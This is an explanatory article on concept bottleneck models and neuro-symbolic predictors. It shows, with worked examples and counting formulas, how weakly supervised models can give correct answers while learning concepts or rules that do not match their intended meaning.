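# Concept bottleneck models and the ambiguity of concept meaning under weak supervision

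## What is a concept bottleneck model, and where do its concepts get their meaning?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. It first uses an input, most often an image, to predict a short list of properties with human-readable names, such as "bone spur" or "striped chest". It then works out the answer from those predicted properties alone. The properties are called concepts, and the layer that holds them is called the bottleneck because everything the model uses from the input has to pass through it. The design appeals to researchers who want models that people can understand, since a person can read the concepts and change them. That only helps if the concepts match their names. When people have marked the true concepts on few or no training examples, several meanings can fit the same data equally well, and a model can then give right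 answers with concepts that don't match their names.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a photograph of a living room as its example. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns the pixels into one number per concept: 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "brightness", 0.8 for "bed". A second and usually much simpler part, the inference layer, turns these numbers into an answer. In most published models it is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the score for "bedroom" against "living room" is 4 × bed − 2, then a "bed" value of 0.8 gives a score of 1.2, and the model answers "bedroom". But the photograph shows no bed. A user who notices the mistake can set "bed" to 0, which lowers the score to −2 and changes the answer to "living room" without retraining.

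Here "bed" can mean either the ground-truth concept, which is whether the photograph shows a bed, or the learned concept, which is whatever makes the unit labelled "bed" produce a high number. The two-part architecture does not ensure that these match, so training has to align them.

### Training the two parts

In the original design every training example consists of an image x, a task label y (the correct final answer) and a set of concept annotations c (the recorded true value of each concept). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its standard recipe. The idea was older. In 2009 other groups had recognised faces and animals by way of named attributes, but neural networks that went straight from image to answer soon overtook those systems in accuracy. The 2020 recipe converts such a network into a bottleneck model. The developer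 resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards its annotation. With g for the concept extractor and f for the inference layer, the loss over training examples i and concepts j is

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term grows when the answer is wrong, and the second grows when a concept differs from its annotation. The number λ sets how much the concept errors count.

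Joint training minimises the whole expression at once. It lets errors in the final answer change the concepts, which can improve accuracy but can also make a unit represent something other than the concept it is named after. Sequential training fits the extractor to the annotations first, freezes it, and then trains the inference layer on the extractor's outputs, so the inference layer can adapt to the extractor's usual mistakes. Independent training fits the extractor to the annotations and separately trains the inference layer on the true concept values, so the inference layer first receives predicted concepts when the model goes into use.

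Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that when λ = 0, the concept term vanishes and joint training produces an ordinary black box. They also distinguish hard bottlenecks, which pass on only a 0 or a 1 for each concept, from soft ones, which pass on the probability itself. The exact value of a soft concept can carry extra information about the answer, a problem known as leakage.

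### The 2020 experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contained 36,369 knee X-rays, and the task was to predict a four-level grade of osteoarthritis. Its ten concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing, came from radiologists, who use the same signs to assign the grade. The second contained 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

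For comparison, they trained a standard network with the same narrow layer but without the concept term. To test whether that network had learned the concepts anyway, they fitted linear probes, which are small models that predict a known concept from another network's internal activations. The table gives the errors on held-out data. For the X-rays, these are root-mean-square errors (the grade runs from 0 to 3, and the concepts are on a standardised scale). For the birds, they are the share of wrong predictions.

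| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues called this competitive accuracy, which is fair for these two tasks, where experts had already worked out a good list of concepts. Accuracy is not competitive on every task, because a bottleneck discards whatever the concept list leaves out. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still lists an accuracy gap to opaque models among the design's basic limitations.

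The bottleneck also reduced errors when the image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind at test time. The standard network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. They argue that because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, the extractor is trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any one of them. They add that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily give the same protection.

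A program then simulated corrections by hand by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded true values. On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, the program corrected related attributes together, such as everything about wing colour, and it took several such groups to produce a large gain. Independently trained models benefited most, as one would expect, since their inference layer had learned from true concept values.

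When Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ, the weight on the concept loss, at only 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse rather than better. Its concept units had diverged from their annotations, and its inference layer had learned to use the diverged values. This happened even though the dataset was fully annotated, because the annotations counted for too little in the loss.

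### What the design promises

Knab and colleagues list three benefits. First, the concept values explain the answer. Second, a user can correct a wrong value to get a better answer, or change a value to see how the answer changes. Third, a developer can debug the model in parts. If the model labels a living room "bedroom", either the extractor detected a bed that isn't there or the inference layer produced the wrong answer from correct concepts, and these faults need different repairs.

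There is little evidence on whether concept bottleneck models actually help people make decisions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the larger studies, with 705 participants in all. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, each person saw ten photographs and tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts and classified eight of the ten photographs correctly. Participants without help classified 73% of the sparrows correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw only the model's answer, 82% for those who also saw its concepts, and 83% for those who could change the concepts. The differences among the three assisted groups were not statistically significant.

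A clearer gain appeared only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 35% of the last group who never interacted with a concept. The rest reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the answer, though those who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Being able to change concepts brought no such gain with the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of judgement. In both studies people mostly corrected concepts that were wrong, so they seem to have understood what the tool was for. Bogani and colleagues conclude that the design helps when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to identify and the user engages with them.

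All of this assumes that the learned concepts match the ground-truth ones. If the unit labelled "bed" actually responds to pillows, the explanation is false, correcting the unit may do harm, and a developer looking for the fault will look in the wrong place.

### Where the meaning comes from

Knab and colleagues separate two questions that earlier work tended to conflate. Concept semantics covers which concepts a model should have and what they mean, while concept grounding covers how the model detects them in the data. For example, choosing "bed" as a concept and deciding what counts as a bed is semantics, and getting a unit to respond to beds is grounding. Grounding can fail even if someone chose the word carefully. Most models start with semantics and then ground the concepts. In some others, an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the data, and a person or a language model then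 names them.

The field has grown quickly, though these questions remain open. Of the more than 100 works in the survey, two date from 2020, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025, and over 80% deal only with images. Much of the recent growth comes from attempts to do without full annotation because it is expensive. Much of this work falls between the two extremes that *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes, which are concepts fully annotated by humans and concepts learned from the task alone.

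Full annotation gives concepts the firmest grounding, but the annotations can be inconsistent or fail to match the image. In the bird data, each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and some workers wrote "red" where others wrote "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. Bogani and colleagues note that a bird photographed from behind can then be labelled "striped breast" even though its breast isn't visible. For their own study, they picked photographs that showed all six concepts and checked the annotations by hand.

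Annotating only some of the examples is cheaper. In the experiments of *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), as few as 5% of the training images had concept labels, and the rest had only class labels. The models detected concepts better as the annotated share grew. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a method that gives each unannotated image provisional concept labels based on the annotated images it most resembles. Training then encourages these labels to agree with a map of where each concept seems to appear in the image.

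Another model can also produce the annotations. The usual choice is a vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can score how well a phrase fits a picture. Such labels cost little, but they are noisy and often incomplete. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports tests that kept only 30%, 10% or 3% of CLIP's labels. When trained on these labels, the unit called "striped chest" learns what CLIP scores as a striped chest, which may differ from what a person would mark.

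These arrangements count as weak supervision when concept annotations are partial, noisy or absent and the model has to learn its concepts mainly from the task labels. In the two remaining cases there are no concept annotations at all.

In the first of them, the developer knows the rule that connects concepts to answers and supplies it. Models of this kind are neuro-symbolic predictors: a neural network extracts the concepts, and a logical rule, fixed in advance, does the work of the inference layer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain them with a driving example. From a dashcam image the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise. DeepProbLog, perhaps the best-known system of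 this type, computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that are consistent with it:

$$p(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_{c \text{ consistent with } y} p(c \mid x)$$

Three combinations of red light and pedestrian lead to "stop": both present (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), only the red light (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) and only the pedestrian (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Their total probability is 0.92. The rule does not use the green light. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the total probability of the correct answer, no matter which combinations supply it.

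Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, gave a system the rule for addition and pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum, such as a 3 and a 5 with the label 8. The system learned to add without labels for single digits, and did so faster and more accurately than an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly. It could then add three-digit numbers without further training. This would have been hard if its units had stood for the wrong digits, so in this case the units had learned the digits they were named after.

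When a model uses a rule, each unit gets its name from its place in the formula. The person who writes "stop if red light or pedestrian" means two particular things, but the extractor receives only images and the labels "stop" and "go". Red lights and pedestrians have the same role in this rule, so training doesn't penalize a model that confuses them. Marconato and colleagues call this failure a reasoning shortcut. They add that people easily overlook it because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means whatever the programmer intended.

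A model trained only on task labels doesn't even have a rule from which its units could take their names. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls such concepts anonymous. Someone has to work out afterwards what each unit stands for, perhaps by comparing the units with annotated data, and there may be no clean match. The standard network in the 2020 experiments, for example, had as many units in its narrow layer as there were concepts, and it predicted the answers well. Yet probes fitted using the true annotations recovered its concepts with 9.3% error on the birds, against about 3% for a bottleneck model. A developer can still label one of the standard network's units "striped chest", but no term in the loss depended on whether a chest was striped, so the label may be wrong.

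## How can a model give right answers with wrong concepts?

Suppose the driving rule from earlier, "stop if red light or pedestrian", is correct and only the concept extractor learns. The table shows what two faulty extractors would output for each kind of image.

| What the image shows | Swapped extractor | Merged extractor | Answer in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
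| Only a red light | Only a pedestrian | Only a red light | Stop |
| Only a pedestrian | Only a red light | Only a red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Only a red light | Stop |

The swapped extractor labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The merged extractor has a "red light" unit that responds to either one and a "pedestrian" unit that never responds. With either extractor, the rule still produces the right answer in all four rows.

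More data would not help. A system such as DeepProbLog trains by maximising the average log-probability of the correct labels,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p(y \mid x)$$

Each term is at most 0, and it equals 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1. The intended, swapped and merged extractors all score 0 on every image, so they tie however many images there are. Gaps and noise in the data don't cause the tie either, because the table already includes every combination of the two concepts and assumes that every label is correct. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and trace the problem mainly to the rule, since the problem can arise whenever the same answer follows from more than one combination of concepts. A network may still learn the intended concepts, since pedestrians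 and traffic lights look different, but doing so doesn't improve its score.

### The concept map

Let g be the ground-truth concept values of an image, in the order (pedestrian, red light), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The concept map α takes these true values to the concept values the model outputs. For the swapped extractor, α(1,0) = (0,1) and α(0,1) = (1,0). For the merged extractor, α(1,0), α(0,1) and α(1,1) are all (0,1). If an extractor always gets the concepts right, α(g) = g for every g, so α is the identity.

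Let β be the rule, so that β(1,0) is "stop". A concept map is a reasoning shortcut if it meets two conditions:

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data,} \qquad \alpha(g) \neq g\ \text{ for at least one } g$$

The left-hand condition is that the rule gives the same answer for the learned concepts as for the true ones, so the model fits every training label. The right-hand condition is that the learned concepts are wrong somewhere, possibly only on a combination that never occurs in training. The same β appears on both sides of the equation because the rule is fixed, and a model that also learns its rule can go wrong in more ways.

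Marconato and colleagues reserved the term for concepts that are wrong even though the model fits the labels as well as any model could. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as those of an extractor that misses pedestrians at night. Its concepts are also poor, but it gets some training answers wrong, and more images or longer training can correct it.

The definition also makes the idealised assumptions that an image fully determines its true concepts, which fails if a van hides the pedestrian, and that the rule gives exactly one answer for each combination of concepts. Real extractors output probabilities and may treat two images with the same true concepts differently. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues therefore define α(g) more generally as the extractor's average output over all images with true concept values g.

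If two concept maps both fit the labels perfectly, so does any probabilistic mixture of them, which makes the number of solutions infinite. This holds at least when the inference layer uses probabilistic logic, as DeepProbLog does. Many systems can't express all of these mixtures because they predict each concept independently. Suppose an image shows only a pedestrian, and the model should give equal probability to "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light". If it gives each concept a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to "neither", which leads to the wrong answer. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes how a model with independent concepts therefore settles on one of the interchangeable combinations without any evidence for preferring it.

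### Counting the alternatives

For a given rule and training set, one can count the concept maps that fit. Let 𝒜 be the set of all maps the extractor could learn, and let supp(G) be the set of concept combinations that occur in training. The counting formula of Marconato and colleagues from 2023 is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\}$$

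The term in braces is 1 for each map that gives the right label on every training combination and 0 for every other map. The total, N, includes the identity, which is not a shortcut, so there are N − 1 shortcuts.

The sum has a short form if the training data contain every combination and the extractor can learn any map at all. Suppose that n<sub>y</sub> combinations lead to the answer y. Each of them has to map to one of those same n<sub>y</sub> combinations, and the choices are independent, so there are n<sub>y</sub> to the power n<sub>y</sub> ways to do it. Multiplying over the answers gives

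$$N = \prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}$$

In the driving example, three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go". That makes 3³ × 1¹ = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so 00 and 11 give 0, while 01 and 10 give 1. A map can send each of these four combinations to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. To preserve the answer, a map has to send 00 and 11 to combinations in {00, 11}, which it can do in four ways, and likewise for 01 and 10. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 maps, which are the cells of this table.

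| | Keeps 01 and 10 | Exchanges 01 and 10 | Sends both to 01 | Sends both to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps 00 and 11** | Intended map | Swaps the bits | Merges one pair | Merges one pair |
| **Exchanges 00 and 11** | Swaps and flips the bits | Flips both bits | Merges one pair | Merges one pair |
| **Sends both to 00** | Merges one pair | Merges one pair | Merges both pairs | Merges both pairs |
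| **Sends both to 11** | Merges one pair | Merges one pair | Merges both pairs | Merges both pairs |

Fifteen of the maps are unintended. Three of these swap the bits, flip them, or do both. They lose no information, so a person who discovers the change can undo it by renaming the units and their values. The other 12 map different combinations of bits to the same concept values, and renaming cannot separate them again.

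The four maps that merge both pairs are the most extreme. One of them sends 00 and 11 to 00, and 01 and 10 to 01. Its first bit is always 0 and its second bit is the answer, so the extractor computes the answer itself and the rule only copies it. Someone who reads the two "concepts" learns nothing about the image beyond the answer.

More maps fit when the training data has gaps. If 11 never occurs in training, a map can send it to any of the four pairs of bits, and the number of maps that fit rises from 16 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. Larger tasks allow far more maps, even with complete data. The exclusive-or of three bits allows 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. For the sum of two handwritten digits, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ if one network reads both images together. If the same network reads each image separately, and training covers every pair, only the intended map fits. This helps to explain why DeepProbLog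 could learn the digits from their sums.

A model that reads each image separately can still learn the wrong concepts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with the digits 0 to 3, where the model is told only that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the images of 1 and 2 do too. Even if it must use each digit exactly once, eight assignments fit, including one that swaps 1 and 2. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with weaker supervision, where the model sees three digit images and no given sum, and only has to make the first two digits add up to the third. It can do so by reading every image as 0.

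These counts don't measure how likely a network is to learn any particular map, and most of the 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps are arbitrary tables that a network would be unlikely to learn. The count also depends on which maps are allowed. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that counts only maps in which each learned bit depends on a single true bit. For the exclusive-or of three bits, it finds 24 maps, while the general formula gives 65,536. A developer mainly needs to know whether any unintended map remains, and even that can be hard to determine. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of constraints leaves no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

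### What goes wrong later

Marconato and colleagues (2023) give the example of a developer reusing the trained extractor in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rule is correct, and the extractor made no errors under the old one. With the merged extractor, the "pedestrian" unit never responds, so the ambulance drives on in every scene with a pedestrian. With the swapped extractor, it drives on when a pedestrian is in the road and there is no red light, and it stops at red lights when the road is clear. These errors appear because the new rule requires different actions in two situations that had the same answer under the old rule. When Bortolotti and colleagues tested such a rule change on synthetic traffic scenes, DeepProbLog's score for correct actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62 out of 1.

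The explanations are wrong even if the rule stays the same. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car stops, but the explanation is a red light with either faulty extractor. A passenger who sees no red light might set that concept to 0. Both concepts are then 0, and the answer changes from "stop" to "go". The correction is accurate about the light, but it removes the only signal that a pedestrian was there.

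Formal verification has a similar weakness. An engineer uses software to prove that a model has some property, such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". The software needs a definition of "pedestrian", and in neuro-symbolic verification a trained extractor supplies it. If that extractor is the swapped one, the proof shows that the car stops at red lights. If it is the merged one, "pedestrian" is never true, so the property holds trivially and the proof would succeed even for a car that never stopped. Marra and colleagues point out that such guarantees cover what the user wanted only if the model's symbols mean what the user intended.

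The errors can also spread to new concepts. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues imagine a developer training the faulty driving model further, with a new rule that the car must also stop at stop signs. Because the "red light" concept already covers things that aren't red lights, the extractor may come to treat stop signs as red lights too. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), which introduced the term "reasoning shortcut", studied models that learn a series of tasks with shared concepts. It found that shortcuts corrupted the concepts, which hurt performance across the series, even when the models had detailed rules and applied them exactly.

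### When right answers are enough

One could reasonably reply that the model did what its developer trained it to do. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues accept much of this. They write that shortcuts are not an issue when the only goal is accurate answers that comply with the rule, because a model with a shortcut can match an unaffected one on both counts. For example, a program that adds pairs of handwritten digits can misread them harmlessly if it always gets the sum right and no one uses its readings for anything else.

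That defence holds as long as the rule stays the same, people and other programs use only the answers, and new inputs contain the same combinations of concepts as the training data. The last condition is easy to overlook because a system like DeepProbLog does guarantee that its answer follows the rule, but only as applied to the concepts it has predicted. Whether the answer also agrees with what is in front of the car depends on α, and a perfect fit ensures that agreement only for combinations that occurred in training.

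Suppose the training images never showed a pedestrian without a red light. An extractor that detects red lights but ignores pedestrians would then fit every label. The first time a pedestrian appears without a red light, the extractor outputs "neither", the rule correctly turns "neither" into "go", and the car drives towards the pedestrian.

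## What changes when the model also learns how to combine its concepts?

In the driving example, the rule was correct from the start, so only the extractor could go wrong. An ordinary concept bottleneck model starts without a rule and learns its inference layer from the same task labels that shape its concepts, so the two parts can adapt to each other. An odd set of concepts can then produce correct answers if the inference layer learns a rule that fits them.

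Some errors under a fixed rule are also no longer errors when the model learns the rule without concept annotations. For example, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights is wrong under a fixed rule. With a learned rule, the units have no names yet, so whoever inspects them can call the first unit "red light" and the second "pedestrian".

### Which changes are harmless

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues defined which changes of this kind to accept. Let β\* be the correct rule and β the rule the model has learned, with α as the concept map from before. The model has the intended semantics if there are a reordering π of the concepts and an invertible renaming ψ of each concept's values such that

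$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

P<sub>π</sub> reorders the true concepts g. Then ψ renames each concept's values separately, never giving two of them the same new name. The learned concepts c are therefore the true concepts, perhaps reordered and with renamed values, and the inference layer undoes these changes before it applies the correct rule.

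Suppose a driving model's first unit outputs 1 when there is no red light, and its second outputs 1 when there is a pedestrian. The two concepts are swapped from their intended order, and the red-light concept is negated. If the model has learned "stop if the first unit is 0 or the second is 1", it still has the intended semantics. Substituting one equation into the other gives β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g, so the model also answers correctly on combinations that never occurred in training.

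Bortolotti and colleagues report a model that learned both the digits and their addition from sums alone. It used the value 0 for a handwritten 4 and the value 4 for a handwritten 9, so in its learned table 0 and 0 made 8, and 0 and 4 made 13. When each value was renamed to the digit it stood for, the table was ordinary addition.

To name the learned concepts, researchers usually run the model on some annotated images and use a matching algorithm to pair learned concepts with true ones in the way that maximizes their total correlation. The algorithm always returns a pairing, even when no good one exists. Marconato and colleagues warn that renaming works only if the model has already learned the true concepts up to reordering and renaming, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

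### Wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or both

A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair (α, β) that fits the training labels as well as any pair could but lacks the intended semantics. It can take three forms.

The model can learn the correct rule but the wrong concepts, which gives the same result as an ordinary reasoning shortcut. For instance, the merged extractor from the driving example, whose "red light" unit also responds to pedestrians, fits the labels when paired with the correct rule, "stop if red light or pedestrian".

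Even when the concepts are correct, the model can learn the wrong rule, but only if some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data. If every combination occurs, the labels determine the rule's answer for each one. But suppose again that pedestrians appeared only with red lights. The model could detect both perfectly and still fail later because it had learned the rule "stop if red light". Concept annotations don't prevent this, because they constrain only the extractor. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the inference layer can use either one, regardless of how the correct rule uses them.

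Finally, both parts can be wrong in ways that cancel out on the training data. This cannot happen when the rule is fixed and correct, and most of the new solutions counted below are of this kind.

Any of these forms of joint reasoning shortcut can arise even when the model uses only the relevant parts of the image. In machine learning, "shortcut" usually means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the answer, such as the background of a photograph. Relying on such a cue can also lead to a joint reasoning shortcut.

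### Counting the pairs for exclusive-or

When the rule is fixed as the exclusive-or of two bits, 16 of the 256 concept maps fit, and 15 of those are unintended. If the model also learns the rule, it can learn any table that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the four combinations of learned bits. There are 2⁴ = 16 such tables, which gives 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of map and rule.

Take a rule that answers 1 for m of the four learned combinations and 0 for the other 4 − m. The true combinations 01 and 10 need the answer 1, so the extractor can send each of them to any of the m. It can send 00 and 11, which need the answer 0, to any of the 4 − m. That makes m²(4 − m)² maps for this rule. Adding up over all the rules gives

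$$\sum_{m=0}^{4} \binom{4}{m}\, m^2 (4-m)^2 \;=\; 4\cdot 9 + 6\cdot 16 + 4\cdot 9 \;=\; 168$$

The next table sorts these 168 pairs by what the extractor does.

| Extractor | Concept maps | Rules that fit each map | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the two bits, perhaps reordered or flipped | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Keeps all information but mixes the bits | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Merges either 00 with 11 or 01 with 10 | 48 | 2 | 96 |
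| Merges both | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Total | 84 | | 168 |

The 8 pairs in the top row have the intended semantics, because there are two ways to order the bits and two ways to name each bit's values (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The other 160 pairs are joint reasoning shortcuts, compared with 15 under the fixed rule. Three of those 15 only swapped the bits, flipped them or did both, so they now count as harmless.

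The number of maps that fit rises from 16 to 84 because the requirement on the extractor is weaker. Under a fixed rule, the extractor has to output combinations for which that rule gives the right answer. If the rule is learned, the extractor only has to avoid giving the same output to two combinations with different answers, since the inference layer can learn which answer goes with each output.

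In all 16 maps that mix the bits, one unit outputs the answer or its opposite, and the other outputs one of the true bits or its opposite. For instance, the first unit could output the exclusive-or and the second unit the first bit. The learned rule then copies the first unit. No information is missing, since comparing the two units recovers the second bit, but renaming the units separately does not recover it. If someone labels the first unit "second bit" and the second unit "first bit", the first unit's label will be right only half the time. Correcting the second unit won't change the model's answer, although the true answer changes whenever the first bit does.

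The 144 pairs in the next two rows permanently lose information. In 24 of them, the rule is still exclusive-or or its opposite, so only the concepts are wrong. In the other 120, as in the 16 that mix the bits, both the concepts and the rule are wrong. None of these 160 pairs has only the rule wrong, because the training data include every combination of bits. If 11 never occurs in training, the total number of pairs rises from 168 to 384, and a model can read both bits correctly but still learn the wrong rule, such as "or", which differs from exclusive-or only on 11.

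Most published models use a linear inference layer, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum of the concepts, or score, is above a threshold. Such a layer can't compute exclusive-or or its opposite. The scores of 01 and 10 always add up to the same total as those of 00 and 11, so the scores of one pair can't both be above the threshold while those of the other are both below it. All 8 intended pairs need one of these two functions, so a linear layer rules them out, and the 136 pairs that remain all have wrong concepts. A developer who chose a linear layer because it is easy to read would have excluded the correct concepts before training.

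### How much larger the problem becomes

For a larger case, Bortolotti and colleagues used a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. One network reads each digit separately, and its two readings can go into the bottleneck in either order. For the four digits 0 to 3, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts with the correct rule fixed and about 111,000 with a learned rule. (Their main text rounds these to 64 and about 100 thousand and gives the range as 0 to 4, but the counts fit four digits.)

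That comparison overstates the difference. Many of the 111,000 pairs have the same concept map and differ only in what the rule outputs for learned values that the extractor never produces. If we count pairs that behave identically only once, about 120 remain. Counted this way, the exclusive-or example has 76 joint shortcuts rather than 160. Learning the rule still increases the ambiguity, and by more on larger tasks. With eight digits, there are about 262,000 shortcuts under the fixed rule and about 4 million distinct ones under a learned rule. The unadjusted count for the learned rule is about 5 × 10²⁰.

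The unused entries can still affect the answer when a user corrects a concept. If the extractor never outputs the new value, the answer comes from a part of the rule that no training example has shaped.

But a learned rule doesn't always create joint shortcuts. No two digits can share a learned value if the label is the sum itself, if the model reads each digit separately, and if every pair of digits occurs in training. For example, a 3 and a 7 give different sums when added to the same digit, so merging them would cause errors. The only remaining ambiguity is which value stands for which digit, as in the model whose 0 stood for a 4.

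### When the model learns to subtract

The odd-or-even task allows many more unintended solutions, and a gap in its training data can produce wrong answers as well as wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues consider training data that include every pair of digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by coding each digit only as odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second code from the first.

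| Digits | Sum is odd? | Readings | Exclusive-or of the readings | First reading minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even (such as 4 and 2) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd (such as 7 and 3) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even (such as 7 and 2) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (such as 2 and 7), absent from training | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

Subtraction gives the right answer in the first three rows but not in the last, where it gives −1. That isn't a valid answer, and a model that has to choose between 0 and 1 would presumably choose 0, which is nearer. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model without annotations on such data, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. Guessing would have scored far higher on the missing kind, so the model had evidently learned a rule that is wrong for nearly all of those pairs.

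A neuro-symbolic predictor with the correct rule, "add the digits and check whether the result is odd", can also learn to read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. This is an ordinary reasoning shortcut, because it misreads digits such as 7, which it takes for a 1. Its answers are still correct on the missing pairs because 0 + 1 is odd, whereas the learned rule fails on those pairs with the same readings.

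Whether these readings are wrong depends on which concepts the developer meant the model to learn, because the definition measures the model against those. Only oddness matters for the task, so the developer could have asked for "odd or even" rather than the digit, and this extractor would then be correct. Bortolotti and colleagues allow that concept lists at different levels of detail may suit the same task, and they note that a finer list may permit more shortcuts. The subtraction, however, fails on the missing pairs under either list.

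### Why training tends towards the simpler solution

Subtraction and the correct rule both fit every training example, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't distinguish between identifying the digit and identifying only whether it is odd. The solution a model learns therefore depends on how training searches among the possible solutions. Neural networks often learn simpler functions when several fit, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

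For the rule, the difference in complexity is easy to see. If c₁ and c₂ are the two readings, the rules are

$$\text{subtraction: } c_1 - c_2 \qquad\qquad \text{exclusive-or: } c_1 + c_2 - 2\,c_1 c_2$$

A linear layer can learn subtraction, which needs one weight per concept. It can't learn exclusive-or, because that also needs a term for the two concepts together. In their experiments with digits, Bortolotti and colleagues replaced the usual linear layer with one that can weigh combinations of values, so their model could represent the correct rule.

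The concepts become simpler too. An extractor that reads the digits has to tell ten classes apart, and the rule then needs a separate answer for each of the 75 pairs in the training data. If the extractor reads only whether each digit is odd or even, it has to tell just two classes apart, and the rule needs three answers.

Merging may also reinforce itself. Suppose that early in training one learned value happens to give slightly better answers for odd digits than the others. Every image of an odd digit then pushes the extractor towards using that value. As the extractor assigns more images to it, the inference layer gets more examples from which to learn the right answers for that value, which strengthens the push. This account is plausible but not established. Bortolotti and colleagues infer simplicity bias from the merged concepts they found in trained models, and they did not isolate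 its cause. Odd digits don't look alike, so grouping them isn't obviously simple for the extractor.

Developers may also introduce a preference for simple rules. They often add a penalty that pushes most weights in the inference layer to zero, so that each answer depends on only a few concepts and is easier to explain. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that such a penalty would make merging considerably worse in a linear layer, but they did not test this.

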